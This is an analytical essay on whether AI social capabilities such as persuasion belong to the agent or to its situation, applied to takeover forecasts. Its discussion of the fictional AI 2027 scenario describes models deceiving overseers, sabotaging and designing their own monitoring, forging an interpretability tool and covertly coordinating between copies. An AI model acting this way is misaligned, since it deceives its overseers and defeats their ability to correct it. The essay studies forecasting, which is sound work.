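# Which AI capabilities belong to the agent and which depend on the situation

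## What it means for a capability to belong to an agent or to a situation

A capability is something an agent can do, and some capabilities also depend on the agent's situation. If a computer program can multiply two thirty-digit numbers, an exact copy of it can do the same wherever it runs. A manager's capability to dismiss an employee depends partly on the manager's post at the firm. An exact copy of the manager who didn't hold that post could say the same words, but the employee would keep the job.

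The difference matters for judging takeover forecasts, which are scenarios or arguments in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Forecasters often speak of persuasion, deception, negotiation and leadership as if each were an amount of something inside the AI that rises as the AI improves. This reduces each capability to a scalar, a single number on one scale such as "persuasion skill". The simplification does little harm for multiplication, but for dismissal it leaves out most of what decides the outcome, since the employee's contract would still run even if the copy became a far better speaker. It is not obvious whether persuasion or leadership is more like multiplication or dismissal.

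### The duplicate test

A capability is intrinsic if an exact duplicate of the agent would have it in any surroundings. It is relational if a duplicate could lack it because its rivals, audience, position or institutions were different. Position here means whatever an agent has because of its place among others, such as identity, office, money, reputation or access.

The test comes from metaphysics. David Lewis held that perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but differ in their extrinsic ones when their surroundings differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) recounts. Mass is a standard example of an intrinsic property and weight of an extrinsic one, because an object's weight depends on the gravity around it.

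Defining an intrinsic property as one that never differs between duplicates is circular if duplicates are defined as things alike in all their intrinsic properties. In 1998 Rae Langton and Lewis tried to break the circle. They started from an idea usually credited to Jaegwon Kim, that an intrinsic property is one a thing could have if it were lonely, with nothing else in existence. This fails because a lonely thing has the property of being lonely, which is not intrinsic. Langton and Lewis therefore required that a lonely thing could have the property or lack it, and that an accompanied thing could too. Being a cube passes this test, but so does the artificial property of being either a lonely cube or an accompanied non-cube. They therefore excluded disjunctive properties, those formed by joining others with "or", and called the remaining contingent properties that pass the test "basic intrinsic".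 Duplicates are then things with exactly the same basic intrinsic properties, and a property is intrinsic if it never differs between duplicates. *Intrinsicality and Entanglement* ranks this analysis among the most influential to date. Critics have doubted whether anyone can say in a principled way which properties are disjunctive, but that problem does not affect the examples of offices and audiences.

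An agent alone in the universe could still have the ability to multiply two numbers correctly if someone gave them to it, but it could not have the power to dismiss anyone.

Duplicates must be under the same laws of nature, or even a glass and its copy might differ in whether they break. We use "relational" for capabilities that a duplicate could lack, but only for convenience, because the word is not strictly the opposite of "intrinsic". Having longer legs than arms, for example, is relational, yet it involves only the person's own body.

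The test is a thought experiment for people, but it is close to ordinary practice for AI models, because a developer can run two copies of a model with identical parameters in different settings. If the copies regularly accomplish different things, their surroundings are the cause.

### Dispositions, abilities and the case of the key

Words for capabilities describe what would happen under certain conditions, so they resemble words for what philosophers call dispositions. A glass is fragile if it tends to break when struck, and it is fragile even while it sits unbroken on a shelf. The blow is the stimulus, the breaking is the manifestation, and the molecular structure that makes the one lead to the other is the causal basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two problems with the simplest analysis, which says that a thing has a disposition if it would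 show the manifestation given the stimulus. First, packing material around a glass stops it from breaking but, on the usual view, leaves it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Second, some devices remove the disposition at the moment of the stimulus, as a safety switch does if it makes a live wire dead whenever something touches it. A filter that blocks an AI's harmful output resembles the packing, while an alarm that cancels the AI's passwords as soon as it misuses them is more like the switch.

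The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses the word "ability" only for powers that relate an agent to an action, so speaking French is an ability but understanding it, strictly, is not. Some of an agent's dispositions are also not abilities, such as a tendency to get angry when provoked, which is Vetter's example in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*

Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are not intrinsic, contrary to what most philosophers had long assumed. If all dispositions were intrinsic, and capabilities are dispositions, then no capabilities would be relational, and circumstances could only help or hinder intrinsic ones. McKitrick listed four marks of a disposition: it has a characteristic manifestation, certain circumstances typically bring that manifestation about, a statement about what would happen in those circumstances is typically true of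 the thing, and a phrase of the form "disposed to" names it. A key's power to open a certain door, an example McKitrick took from Sydney Shoemaker, has all four marks, yet the key loses this power if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. Similarly, a city stops being vulnerable to air attack if someone builds a defence system outside it that shoots down every hostile aircraft, without any change to the city itself.

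Opponents reply that only the inner basis is real. George Molnar held that the key's disposition is really to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this whatever anyone does to the door. In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) argues that the key even keeps its disposition to open the door after the lock is changed, since it would open the door if someone put the old lock back. Likewise, the city is still vulnerable, since bombs would destroy it if someone destroyed the defences. Park reduces both dispositions to physical structure and uses Ockham's razor to reject extrinsic dispositions, because they would add nothing to the explanation.

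One problem with Park's reply is that if the city is vulnerable with or without its defences, "vulnerable" no longer marks the difference that the defences made, and a general will need another word for it. By the same reasoning, the manager's double has the disposition to dismiss employees because it would dismiss them if the firm appointed it, but then nearly everyone has that disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry agrees with McKitrick that not all dispositions are intrinsic.

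The draft *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?* (Contessa 2010) distinguishes the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic from the claim that the causal bases of all dispositions are intrinsic. This distinction eases much of the disagreement, because one can deny the first claim without denying the second. For example, the power to open a particular door belongs to the key and lock together, even though the shape that the key contributes belongs to the key. Someone judging a forecast needs both facts. The key keeps its shape wherever it goes, so the shape is relevant to what an agent brings to a new situation, but whether the door opens also depends on the lock.

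### General and specific ability

Philosophers distinguish the general ability to do something from the specific ability, which requires that everything needed for the act be in place. A trained tennis player asleep on a train without a racquet has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. The same player has both when standing at the service line with a racquet and ball. People can confuse the two without noticing, and their forecasts can go wrong as a result. For example, a demonstration that an AI can write convincing legal threats is evidence of a general ability, but the claim that it could frighten a particular company into paying is about a specific one.

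The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities describes two further distinctions. Simon Kittle separates global abilities, which an agent can exercise across a wide range of circumstances, from local ones. A player who can serve only on a good court without wind has a general ability that is quite local. Kadri Vihvelin separates narrow abilities, which depend only on agents' internal make-up and are therefore shared by their duplicates, from wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Vihvelin's distinction applies the duplicate test to abilities. It doesn't concern range, so a narrow ability may be very local and a wide one may work almost everywhere.

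### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* addresses how to establish that an AI model has an ability. It starts from an old philosophical proposal, that people can do whatever they would do if they tried, and adapts it to language models. Its running example is Kevin, who supposedly can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

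The tester first defines the task as a set of cases and a rule for what counts as success in each. For Kevin, the cases are vases, and success is a verdict that matches what the tester already knows. For two-digit addition, the cases are pairs of numbers, and success is the right sum. The choice of cases matters because a test on Yuan dynasty vases supports a claim about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

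The background conditions are everything that stays fixed during the test. For Kevin, these include the lighting and whether he may pick up the vase. For a language model, they include the wording of the prompt, the procedure for picking each next word from the model's scores, and any filters or tools used with the model.

One success under one set of conditions is weak evidence that a model has a capability, because the model may have been lucky. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every word fragment at random. It could produce any answer that a good model produces, even though it is able to do almost nothing. They therefore require reliable success over many cases. They also don't treat a single failure as proof that the capability is missing. Kevin still has the ability to spot forgeries when the light is bad, and a model that fails under one prompt may succeed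 under another. So they look for some set of conditions under which success is reliable.

A model can also give a correct answer by coincidence. If it is told to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for 23 plus 34, it answers correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases by requiring that the model try to do the task, meaning that the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They leave open whether this is trying in any richer sense. They also offer a behavioural check. An output directed at addition should change when 23 is changed to 24, but stay the same when the plus sign is replaced with the words "the sum of". The tester discards outputs that fail the check and scores the rest.

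A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the test cases when it tries. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the check for this is fallible, because behaviour never fully settles which explanation is best, and for some tasks, such as translation, it is hard to find any change to the input that leaves the task untouched. They also acknowledge a harder case, in which training works so well that a model never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. To fix this, they suggest requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result.

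The phrase "some set of background conditions" is deliberately broad, so that general ability covers whatever anyone could get out of the model. For one particular use, Harding and Sharadin define a deployment-specific ability. The tester holds fixed whatever the user cannot change and tries only inputs that could actually occur. Either kind of ability can exist without the other. If Kevin has merely memorised a collection of vases, he lacks the general ability, but an auctioneer who handles only those vases can safely employ him. If a perfect filter stops every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability to do harm but lacks that ability in the deployment.

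Letting the tester choose the prompt freely works for addition, which can be tested without reference to anyone else. Deception is harder to test because it succeeds only if someone comes to hold a false belief, so the people are as much a part of the test as the prompt. Harding and Sharadin's initial examples of ability claims include the claim that CICERO, Meta's system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, can deceive humans. If a tester may choose those humans freely, almost any fluent system can deceive, because some tired or trusting person will believe it. A claim that a system can deceive is therefore nearly empty until someone specifies the audience.

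### Where the agent ends

Applying the duplicate test requires first deciding what to duplicate. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of word fragments and scores every possible next fragment. They count everything else as background, including the software that cuts text into fragments. They regard this choice as largely a convention and suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a feature that stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. When developers chain many calls to a model together in an elaborate program, it can make sense to treat the whole program as a new model.

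Whether a capability belongs to the agent depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If a perfect filter blocks a model's harmful text, the model alone can still produce that text, but the system made up of the model and the filter cannot.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent consists of a language model, a program for running code, and access to a company's bank account. If only the model counts as the agent, its ability to run code depends on its situation. If the program counts too, that ability is intrinsic, because a duplicate of the agent would include the program. The bank account is harder to count as part of the agent. A duplicate could have the same password, but copying the agent would not create a second balance, because the money is an entry in the bank's records and a claim that the bank honours. More generally, an agent can be defined to include its tools, but it can include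 its standing with other people only if it also includes those people, in which case the "agent" is a firm or a state.

Either boundary works if applied consistently. Problems arise when someone measures a system with its tools and accounts attached, credits the result to the model, and then predicts how the result will grow as the model improves.

### Four kinds of dependence

Calling a capability relational leaves open what it depends on. There are at least four candidates, and writers on AI often run them together.

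A capability may depend on a rival. Finding good chess moves is intrinsic to a player, but being able to beat the strongest player in the room is not, because an exact copy of the player in another room may face someone better. If the rivals improve, the player becomes less likely to beat them, even if the player's own chess has not changed.

A capability may depend on an audience. A joke in French fails on listeners who know no French, however well the comedian tells it. Lewis (1997) notes in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and they give the response jointly. Persuasion seems to work this way, since the speaker provides the argument and the listener changes their mind. Unlike a rival, who succeeds by making the agent fail, a listener may be indifferent, suspicious, or eager to hear good news.

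A capability can also depend on a third thing, the agent's position. A manager's duplicate doesn't hold the manager's office, and a stranger who speaks exactly like a chief executive doesn't have the chief executive's reputation.

Positions get their force from institutions, which are the rules and practices behind them. Institutions and positions can change separately. Suppose a new law requires a labour court to approve every dismissal. The manager keeps the same post but can no longer end anyone's employment just by saying so. A person's position can also change while the law stays the same, as when the firm appoints someone else as manager.

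Dependence on a rival or an audience differs from dependence on position or institutions in the kind of relation involved. Some relations, such as being made of the same kind of metal, depend only on the two things themselves and how they stand to each other. Others, such as being as popular as someone else, also depend on third parties. Given the rules of chess, who would usually win depends mostly on the two players, and whether a listener follows a joke depends mostly on the comedian and the listener. Whether a manager can dismiss an employee also depends on the firm and the courts, so studying only the two people is not enough. Dependence on third parties is the easiest kind to overlook in a laboratory, where the experimenter usually supplies the rules and roles.

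Real cases mix the four. A union leader who negotiates a pay rise needs members who will strike, an employer less patient than the members, the office of leader, and a law that makes the agreement binding.

### Why relational does not mean weak

A relational capability can still work across many situations. A master key opens a door only because of the lock on it, so each of its powers is relational by McKitrick's reasoning, yet it opens every door in the building. Similarly, a chess player's victory over any given opponent depends on that opponent, but a strong player is good at finding moves in every game and beats most people without knowing anything about them. Transfer is how far an agent's advantage in one situation carries over to another. Comparative skills can transfer very well if winning one contest takes the same abilities as winning the next.

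Intrinsic capabilities can be weak. A model that has memorised the answers to one examination keeps them in every situation, but they are useless for any other examination.

The duplicate test shows what a capability depends on. It does not show the capability's reach or its ceiling, which is the highest chance of success that a situation allows however able the agent is. A takeover forecast isn't wrong just because it relies on a relational capability, but it needs some explanation of why the audiences and institutions involved would keep responding as they did where the capability was observed. This is easy to explain for a master key, because one locksmith fitted all the locks to it. It would be hard to explain at all for a manager's authority, because the power to dismiss people at one firm doesn't extend to other firms.

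## Stating a forecast's capability claim in full

A forecast has to specify which people would respond to an AI, and how, before it can explain why they would keep responding. Many forecasts of social capability give only the AI's level of skill.

### Social capabilities as levels

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an influential early example, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes their uses. Intelligence amplification lets the AI improve itself, and strategizing lets it achieve distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation lets it escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what it wants. The others are hacking, technology research and economic productivity, which could bring it hardware, weapons and money.

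Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Whether an AI has a superpower therefore depends partly on its rivals, and an exact copy of the AI would have none in a world where they were equally able. The comparison is fairly clear for hacking but harder to interpret for social manipulation, because the rest of civilisation includes the AI's audience as well as its rivals. An AI might write better appeals than every advertiser and political party combined and still not persuade people who ignore all such appeals.

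TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress towards an AI takeover, gives capability levels as scores. Two campaigning groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched it in January 2026. It describes four takeover scenarios and lists the capabilities each requires. Takeover by self-improvement requires only one, AI development. Takeover by persuasion and manipulation requires six, including long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims that such takeovers become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities.

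In another scenario, AIs "at powerful positions" take over by colluding. The listed requirements are long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. The powerful positions appear in the scenario's title but not in this list, although AIs with all three skills would have little power to use in a takeover without them.

TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page uses one test for each capability. It defines persuasion as shaping people's beliefs and convincing them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, including unethical acts. The score, 60% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word. The page defines political strategy as the social modelling and planning needed to gain influence among many actors, but its score comes from ForecastBench, which tests predictions of future events. Neither test involves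 an official with something to lose. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones on the page, but running them on the same tests wouldn't fix this. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* acknowledges that the site's makers don't know exactly where the dangerous levels lie and can't always measure them reliably.

AI companies also use levels to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI graded the risk from persuasion on a scale from "low" to "critical". Its recent models had reached "medium" when it dropped the category in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It tracks biological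 and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even among the areas OpenAI had marked for further research. OpenAI had largely replaced a threshold for the model with controls on its situation. Most of those controls restrain customers, so they would do less about a model that lobbied inside the company that built it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework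 again in August 2026. But when OpenAI assessed its Astra model in *Path to Astra* that September, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory and tests for it with human participants. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. They assess separately how well manipulation works and how readily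 the model attempts it.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps the level in its section on misuse by people, not its section on misaligned models, although a takeover forecast usually concerns an AI acting for itself. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also points out that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

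### What Agent-5 needs from its situation

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a takeover story in enough detail to show what a capability level leaves out. By autumn 2027, Agent-4, a model built by the fictional American company OpenBrain, is secretly working against the company. Staff find warning signs, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. In the "race" ending, one of two, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

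The chapter "Superhuman Politicking" covers November 2027, when OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. In "The Agent-5 Collective", set in December, the AI's influence spreads through the US government. The table below separates what each feat requires of the AI from what it requires of the AI's situation.

| Feat | From the AI | From the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps alarming evidence from the committee | A sense of what would alarm its members; skill at sabotaging the monitoring | Access to internal messages and email; a large part in designing its own monitoring; monitors that are obsolete or on its side |
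| Supplies evidence that it is safe | The technical skill to forge a tool for reading models' thoughts; speed and polish | Staff who can read its code but can't understand it; colleagues who think that doubters sound like conspiracy theorists |
| Gets more autonomy from the committee | Striking prototypes and plans | An earlier vote to continue; months without visible harm; a Chinese rival a few months behind |
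| Becomes a trusted adviser to officials | Excellent, fast advice; charismatic video avatars | Direct access to Congress, the Cabinet and military leaders; competitors who outperform anyone who refuses to use it |
| Trades favours between politicians | Knowledge of who wants what | Conversations with many of them at once; hidden ways to pass secrets between its copies |
| Survives accusations that it is gathering power | Caution about breaking rules | Only circumstantial evidence against it; earlier AI scares that came to nothing |

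The two columns are not independent, because the AIs earn part of their position through their abilities. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity partly because it is superhumanly good at hacking, and officials come to trust Agent-5 because its advice is useful. But the AIs didn't create the rivalry with China, and the AI Futures Project remarks that the committee isn't especially hard to persuade. Its *Summary* of the scenario credits the AI with superhuman planning and persuasion, but adds that getting people to deploy it widely is "not very difficult" because they wanted to anyway.

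One of the most important decisions in these chapters requires no persuasion by Agent-5. China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public supports negotiating. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

Agent-5 also has limits that more charm wouldn't remove. It could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down if they tried. So it works through existing politics and waits until it has more control.

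The other ending is close to a duplicate test. It starts from the same moment with the same Agent-4, but the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies share, brings in outside researchers and questions isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Two committee members changing their minds is enough to determine whether the same model succeeds in deceiving the company. AI 2027 presents the outcome as depending heavily on institutions, though a story is not evidence of how real committees or AIs behave.

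The web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has a box on superpersuasion, meaning persuasive power far beyond that of the most persuasive humans. It says *AI 2027* is "intentionally not claiming that superintelligent AI can convince any human of anything". An AI might be able to type some text that makes a typical person betray their country, according to the box, but the story doesn't use this because it is uncertain. Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, but very well, and it gives better advice than any human lobbyist could.

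AI 2027 adds that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist. It predicts that Agent-5 would be much better than the best humans, and so says the story, if anything, understates the danger.

This answers critics who reject the scenario because they think nobody could be that persuasive. It also means the story depends mostly on things other than persuasion. A typical lobbyist couldn't forge a tool for reading an AI's thoughts, advise most of the government at once, or design the system that monitors lobbyists. The forgery takes technical skill, which a copy of Agent-5 would have anywhere, but Agent-5 has the monitoring job because OpenBrain assigned it. A critic would do better to ask whether a real company would give that job to a model built by another model already under suspicion, and whether officials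 would have any other source of advice.

### The argument for unlimited growth

*AI 2027* doesn't need the claim that social power grows without limit, but some forecasts do. A forecaster who says that a sufficiently intelligent AI could talk its way past any safeguard is relying on something like this argument:

1. Social skill follows from general intelligence, so a more intelligent AI will be better at persuading, deceiving, negotiating and leading.
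2. The intelligence of AI systems will keep rising, far beyond the human level.
3. The more social skill an agent has, the better its results with people.
4. Therefore, the social power of AI systems will rise with no limit anywhere near.

Bostrom supports the first premise by suggesting that an AI with strong AI research skills might use them to build social skills it lacked. Agent-5 similarly teaches itself to surpass top experts in fields where it had no special training. However, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, points out that training favours skills that are relatively easy to validate, such as coding. A program can check code in seconds, but it can take months to find out whether a minister has really changed their mind. Social skill might therefore follow intelligence only after a delay.

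The second premise concerns AI progress as a whole, and someone can accept it completely and still reject the conclusion.

The third premise is more doubtful. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their great power over other animals. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. The elephant example shows that a large gain in intelligence need not bring much power, but it is weak evidence about AI because elephants don't make plans to control mice and can't talk to them.

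Otto Barten makes a related counterargument that intelligence needs society to become powerful, and society will cooperate only with intelligence that shares its aims. CSIS makes a similar but narrower point that AI can already produce propaganda at scale, but the propaganda needs an audience and integration with platforms to have much political influence. The story in *AI 2027* is a reply to Barten's argument, because society in the story cooperates with an AI that only appears to share its aims. Barten accepts that his argument matters less if some humans are helping the AI.

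Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because results can keep rising without passing a ceiling. In an invented example, an agent with skill *s* succeeds with probability *c* × *s*/(*s* + 1), where *c* is the ceiling. If *c* is 30%, the agent succeeds 15% of the time with a skill of 1, 27% with a skill of 9, and 29.7% with a skill of 99. More skill always helps, but the last elevenfold increase adds less than three percentage points. The argument therefore needs another premise, either that the ceilings are high in the situations that matter or that a capable AI can move to situations where they are higher.

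The argument also assumes that the audience stays as it is while the AI improves. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that *AI 2027* has the same fault, because the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. The essay proposes giving people AI systems that are loyal to them, so that anyone facing a superpersuader would have help from an analyser only slightly less intelligent than it. The essay concedes that getting everyone to use such systems would be very hard on a short timescale, but argues that protecting the main decision-makers might be enough. This would work only if the decision-makers' systems were loyal to them, and the officials in *AI 2027* rely on advice from Agent-5, which is not.

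### A form for restating claims

The following form covers what a level leaves out:

A forecast's full capability claim specifies the agent, its position, the channel it uses, the audience, and what the agent gets that audience to do. It also specifies what the audience gives up by doing it, which checks are in place, how often the agent succeeds, and how soon.

The entry for the agent should specify whether it is a model alone, a model with tools, or thousands of copies working together. The channel might be a chat window, a written report, or control over which documents someone sees. The claim should also include what people risk by agreeing to something, because they will often agree when they risk nothing and refuse when it could end their career. Checks include anything that lets other people notice, block or reverse what is happening.

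Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5's abilities and access to company data make it "better at internal corporate politics than any group of humans". With details from the same chapter, the form turns this into a longer claim:

> About 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory and work inside OpenBrain, where they can read its messages and email. Within a month, they get the ten voting members of the Oversight Committee to give them more autonomy over datacenters, products, lobbying and military research, using reports, prototypes and a forged tool for reading models' thoughts. Most members had already voted to keep using the previous model, and they think refusing would be worse than agreeing because China is close behind. The checks on Agent-5 are older AI models, a monitoring system that Agent-5 largely designed, and a safety team whose warnings the company ignores.

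A reader can now question each part separately, such as whether the committee would still agree if an outside laboratory had to test the forged tool on models with known bad intentions, or if China were three years behind. These questions have little to do with whether Agent-5 is better at politics than humans.

The restated claim still leaves out how often Agent-5 would succeed, because the chapter describes only one attempt. A scenario doesn't need a success rate, but a forecaster who uses this step to estimate the chance of a takeover has to decide whether Agent-5 would win over nine such committees in ten or only two.

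### Too little detail and too much

Leaving a slot blank is an error because readers can then mistake a weak claim for a strong one. "AI will be able to persuade officials" could mean that some AI will persuade some officials of something, or that an AI could persuade any official to do anything, whatever the consequences. If the forecaster doesn't say which they mean, evidence for the first claim can seem to support the second. Google DeepMind's threshold at least has a slot for the context, but how demanding the threshold is depends on which high-stakes contexts the company puts there.

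Filling the slots too narrowly is also an error. Suppose a forecast is only about ten named people, meeting in a particular room the month after a particular vote. No experiment could test it directly, and we would learn little from the outcome about any other committee. Sceptics make this mistake when they dismiss every successful experiment because the real audience would be different, and believers do when they explain away every failure as the result of an unusual setting.

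A detail belongs in the claim if changing it would probably change the outcome. The names of the committee members can be left out, but it matters that most of them had approved the previous model, feared a rival and couldn't check the technical evidence themselves. The claim then also covers real company boards and regulators in a similar position. If many of them have refused requests like Agent-5's, the forecast is weaker, even though none of them has dealt with a superintelligent AI.

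## Measuring how much of a result is due to the agent

Suppose an AI persuades a company's board to give it more autonomy. The AI may be an excellent persuader, the board may agree to almost anything, or the AI's style may suit this board in particular. One meeting isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but researchers can separate them if the same agents each meet several audiences. If they also vary the setting, they can find out what the agents' positions and the rules contribute.

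### The social relations model

Psychologists have a standard method for analysing such encounters, the social relations model, which Larry La Voie and David Kenny developed in the late 1970s. It splits the result of each encounter into five parts:

> result = average + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect + error

The average is taken over all encounters. The actor effect is how far one agent's results, averaged over all its partners, lie above or below that average. The partner effect is how far the results obtained with one partner, averaged over all the agents that act on it, lie above or below the same average. In persuasion the audience is the partner, so the partner effect is large and positive for an audience that believes everybody. The relationship effect is what is specific to one pairing after allowing for how both parties usually do. Error is chance variation that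 wouldn't recur if the same pair met again.

In Kenny's example, people rate each other's intelligence. Actor variance measures how much each rater tends to see everyone as similar, and partner variance measures how much raters agree about who is intelligent. Relationship variance measures how much of a rating is specific to one rater's view of one person.

Most studies of this kind use a round robin, in which everyone in a group interacts with everyone else. An encyclopedia entry, *Social Relations Model*, also describes block designs, which divide the group into subgroups and have people interact only with members of the other subgroups. A block design suits tests of AI persuasion, with the agents in one block and the audiences in the other. In either design, the researcher needs each pair to meet more than once, or needs several measurements of each meeting, to distinguish a good match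 from luck.

### When the effects add

The invented results below show how far three agents shift the opinions of three audiences, in percentage points (pp) on a scale from 0 to 100. Each figure is the average of enough trials to make error negligible.

| | Audience 1 | Audience 2 | Audience 3 | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 14 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent B | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Agent C | 7 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
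| Audience's average | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The overall average is 6, so the actor effects are +4 for A, −1 for B and −3 for C. The partner effects are +4, 0 and −4 for audiences 1, 2 and 3. Adding the average and the two effects gives the exact value in every cell, so the relationship effects are all zero. For example, A with audience 1 is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14, and C with audience 3 is 6 − 3 − 4 = −1.

A beats B by 5 pp and C by 7 pp with every audience, so one number per agent ranks them correctly, and "persuasion skill" is a reasonable name for it. But differences between audiences account for more of the variation (55%) than differences between agents (45%), if we measure variation by squared distances from the overall average. The worst agent does better with the easiest audience (7 pp) than the best agent does with the hardest (6 pp). We can use this number to predict which agent will do better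 with a given audience, but we also need to know the audience to predict how well an agent will do.

### When everything depends on the pairing

With other results, the same calculation leaves nothing for a scalar to describe:

| | Audience 1 | Audience 2 | Audience 3 | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 14 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Agent B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Agent C | 0 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Audience's average | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

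Every agent and every audience averages 7, so all the actor and partner effects are zero. All the variation comes from how agents and audiences are paired. A does 7 pp better than average with audience 1 and 6 pp worse with audience 3, while C does the reverse. A single score per agent would be the same for all three, and it would be badly wrong about A and C whenever it mattered which audience they faced.

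The difference matters to someone who must send one agent to each audience. Every assignment gives a total shift of 18 pp if the effects add. But if the shift depends on which agent is paired with which audience, the total ranges from 8 pp to 34 pp, even though the agents have identical averages.

With audience 1, A comes first, B second and C third in both of these worlds, so an evaluator who tested only that audience couldn't tell which world was real. Running thousands more trials with audience 1 would make the scores more precise, but it wouldn't show whether audience 3 reverses the order. Many AI evaluations have this weakness because they use only one pool of participants or one simulated listener.

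Testing several audiences still doesn't prove that an actor effect is intrinsic, because the effect includes everything an agent takes from one audience to the next, such as its reputation. Suppose the organisers had introduced A as a doctor each time and the other two only by name. A's advantage of 5 pp over B could then come entirely from the title. To find out, the researcher needs to test every agent both with and without the title, which makes 18 combinations instead of nine. If the advantage moves with the title, it belongs to the position. This test is awkward with people, because a real doctor has usually picked up a doctor's manner as well, but it is easy with AI models, since a developer can give identical copies different introductions.

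### Star analysts who change firms

Researchers can rarely assign people to employers at random, but they can study those who change jobs. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 leading stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in their industry. The magazine asks professional investors to score analysts on six criteria, including earnings estimates, stock selection and responsiveness, and gives larger investors' scores more weight.

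Analysts are a good test because little besides the firm changes when they switch jobs. Most stay in the New York area, cover the same industry and serve the same clients. Of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street, 85% thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the firm.

The results contradicted them. In the year after a move, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered five years later. The fall was largest for analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between firms with similar resources did worse for two years, then matched analysts who had stayed. Those who moved to a bigger bank often had no decline, but they didn't improve either. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found no significant decline among star analysts who took teammates along.

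One former star analyst at Merrill Lynch described spending three days, after changing firms, trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill Lynch could have obtained in under an hour. The analyst had the same knowledge as before, but no longer had Merrill Lynch's name and staff.

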